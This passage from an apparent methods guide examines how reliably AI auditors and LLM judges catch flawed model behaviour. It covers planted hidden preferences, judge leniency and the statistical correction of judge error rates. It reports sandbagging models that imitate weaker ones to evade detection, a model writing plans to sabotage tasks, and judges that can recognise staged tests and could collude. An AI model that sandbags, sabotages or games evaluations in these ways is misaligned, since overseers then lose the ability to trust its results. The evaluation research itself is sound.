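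The auditor succeeded in 21 of 24 runs, but those runs covered only eight separate flaws, and running the audit again would probably have found the same seven. A tester should count repeated runs on the same flaw as one case when calculating sensitivity, because they give little evidence of how the auditor would do on a new flaw.

Concealed flaws are harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones. Methods that used only the models' behaviour failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models well. In MALT, by contrast, the model often wrote its plan to sabotage the task in its reasoning.

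An auditor may also miss a flaw because nobody told it to look for that kind. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, gave small models a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. The models behaved normally unless someone asked about animals or drinks. Petri, the open-source audit tool described earlier, comes with 111 scenario instructions and 38 scoring measures, all aimed at misaligned behaviour such as deception. Talaei and colleagues report that with these defaults, Petri under-reports the planted preferences because its auditor does not ask about them and its judge gives no credit for finding them.

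They therefore rewrote the instructions to say that the model had a hidden preference, without saying what it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as auditor and judge in 30 sessions per model.

| Target | Preference | Sessions that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Owls | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fanta | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | Owls | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | Fanta | 8% |

The Qwen model named Fanta in 82% of its answers to direct questions about the topic, yet the auditor failed to identify the preference in more than 90% of sessions. Neither target was related to the auditor, so family bias can't explain the misses.

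Running more sessions would catch more flaws, but it would also produce more false findings. In about a quarter of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. A tester who ran 30 sessions and reported anything that came up once would almost certainly report this bias. Talaei and colleagues instead count how many separate sessions report the same finding.

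Planting a flaw can also damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. A different training method planted the same rules with much less damage. One tool for reading a model's internal state tended to recover the rules better from models that had kept more of their abilities. Testing an auditing tool on damaged models can therefore make it look worse than it is, but it can also make it look better, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces in a model's activations.

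### Judges that are lenient toward everyone

A judge's sensitivity can also change with the rubric. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge assessed the rules one at a time and then all together.

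The judges were more lenient when they saw all the rules together than when they saw each rule alone. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed by a statistically significant amount, nearly always towards finding fewer violations. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57. In another, a chatbot told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but not when it checked the full set.

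The team also measured how often a judge's verdict on a whole set of rules conflicted with its verdicts on the individual rules, for example when it passed a conversation that it had failed on one rule. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Some of that increase may come from false alarms in the separate verdicts. If a judge wrongly finds a violation 2% of the time and checks 57 rules independently, it will wrongly fail about 68% of good conversations. The study had no known correct verdicts to compare against, so it shows that the judges changed their standards but not which standard was right. The change is still a concern for strict rules. One safety rule forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given, and all the judges were less likely to find a violation of it when they checked it as part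 of a larger set.

Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced the inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two. Training the judge or rewriting the rules more clearly also helped. Whichever method they choose, testers should have the judge grade the known cases with the full rubric from the real test, because sensitivity measured on one rule may overstate sensitivity on a rubric with dozens.

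This leniency applies to models both inside and outside the judge's family, so it would appear in the same-family regression as general leniency rather than family bias. Using another company's judge may not help either, since the six judges came from several developers.

### Correcting the score

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can use simple algebra to correct the violation rate the judge reports. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it for medical screening tests.

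The judge flags two groups of replies, the real breaches it catches and the good replies it wrongly fails:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

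Suppose the judge flags 120 of the library's 2,000 conversations, or 6%, and its specificity is 98%. The true rate then depends on its sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04 ÷ 0.88 | 4.5% |
| 70% | 0.04 ÷ 0.68 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 0.04 ÷ 0.48 | 8.3% |
| 30% | 0.04 ÷ 0.28 | 14.3% |

At 70% sensitivity, the correction barely changes the total, but only because the judge's misses and false flags nearly cancel out. The judge caught 82 of about 118 real breaches, missed about 35, and wrongly flagged about 38 good replies. The correction doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it can't help the library find the breaches the judge missed.

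When breaches are rare, small errors in the specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. With 70% sensitivity and 96% specificity, the same 6% would mean a true rate of 3%. With 94% specificity, the corrected rate would be zero, because every flag could be a false alarm.

The correction also supports Hall and Thompson's view that an auditor can be good for estimating how common cases are even if it is poor at finding every one. In the earlier example, the auditor flagged 575 of 10,000 transcripts, or 5.75%. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the corrected rate is 0.0075 ÷ 0.75, or 1%, which is the true rate even though most of the flags were false.

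### How a labelled sample gives an interval

The library knows its judge's error rates only from a sample, so the corrected rate needs a confidence interval that allows for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula. In its simplest form, the variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

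- *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of conversations the judge graded.
- *t* is the corrected rate.
- *c* is the specificity, measured on *m*₀ good replies.
- *s* is the sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ breaches.

(Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers instead of the share of breaches, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their version.)

With 100 known breaches and 500 known good replies, their full method gives the library a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 8.3%. If the library had labelled only 100 good replies and the judge had passed 98 of them, the interval would run from zero to about 9.6%. Adding known breaches would hardly narrow the first interval, because breaches are rare and most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the results to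 decide how many more of each kind to label.

Using the judge does not always give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If people labelled 600 conversations drawn at random from the test, they would find about 35 breaches, which would give an interval of about 4% to 8%. This is slightly narrower than the interval that relies on the judge. The judge saves labelling work when the library reuses the judge's error rates for later tests, but this is safe only if those rates stay the same.

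### Why relatives and strangers need separate error rates

Suppose the library's judge flags 6% of replies from its own family's chatbot and 6% from another company's. Its specificity is 98% for both, but it catches only 50% of breaches by its own family's chatbot, compared with 70% of the other company's. The true breach rates are then 8.3% for its own family's chatbot and 5.9% for the other company's. If the library measures sensitivity only on the other company's replies and uses the result for both chatbots, it will wrongly report equal breach rates.

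Fiedler's experiment shows how badly this can go wrong. Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions.

| Judge | Target | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 | 44% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 | Qwen 2.5 | 55% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 35% | 75% |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 40% | 99% |

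Gemma 4 caught fewer of the wrong answers from its relative, Gemma 3, but this may not be family leniency. The difference could be due to chance, and Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either model, showed a similar pattern. Both judges also wrongly failed a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers. Gemma 3's answers were apparently hard to judge, whichever family the judge came from.

Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Gemma 4's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind, and correcting both scores with Gemma 4's error rates for Qwen widened the gap to 21.8 points. When two models share one set of error rates, the correction divides the gap between them by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which was 0.53 here. If the raw scores rank the models in the wrong order, dividing by a number below 1 increases the error.

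Using separate error rates avoided that confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a method that starts from the rate in a labelled sample of each model's own answers and refines it with the judge's verdicts. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 14 points. No method reliably recovered the true difference with a judge this poor.

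A judge's net error can be similar for related and unrelated models. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it graded. Its net error was −4.1 points for that model and −3.9 for the other three. This is mildly reassuring, but opposite mistakes cancel out in a net error. Overall, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. A tester should therefore compare both sensitivity and specificity between related and unrelated models. With 100 breaches from each group, sensitivities of 50% and 70% would differ by 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33 points.

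The same problem arises whenever a tester applies error rates measured on one kind of material to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs consisted of comments by two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the rates also held for such pairs, which they acknowledge is untested.

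### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unreliable when a judge is little better than chance. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is then close to zero. When Gemma 4 judged Gemma 3's biology answers, the divisor was 0.18 and the interval for Gemma 3's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. Too few labels can also produce impossible results. On one set of films, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In such cases, the tester should have people label more replies instead of publishing a corrected figure.

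A judge that catches every known breach may still miss others. If it misses a share *x* of breaches, its chance of catching all *n* in a test is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *x* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a tester who sees no misses can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is about 10% if the judge catches all of 30 planted breaches, and about 1% if it catches all of 300.

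Even that guarantee applies only to breaches like the ones in the test. Suppose the library's judge catches 90% of planted breaches but only 50% of natural ones, because the planted ones are more obvious. If it flags 6% of conversations, the library will report a corrected rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 8.3%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, and planting a larger number of obvious breaches will only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

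The judge may also recognise the test. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare staged audit transcripts with real programming sessions and pick the more realistic one. It chose the staged transcript only 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the figure to 32.8%. A judge that can spot the known cases may grade them more carefully than the rest, and a colluding judge could do so on purpose. A good result on the known cases would therefore not rule out collusion.

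The library can make its known cases harder to spot by starting from real conversations. It could take one in which the chatbot searched the catalogue, found a copy of *Middlemarch* and correctly said it was on the shelf, then change the search result to show the copy out on loan. The reply would then break the rule, even though the chatbot wrote all of it.
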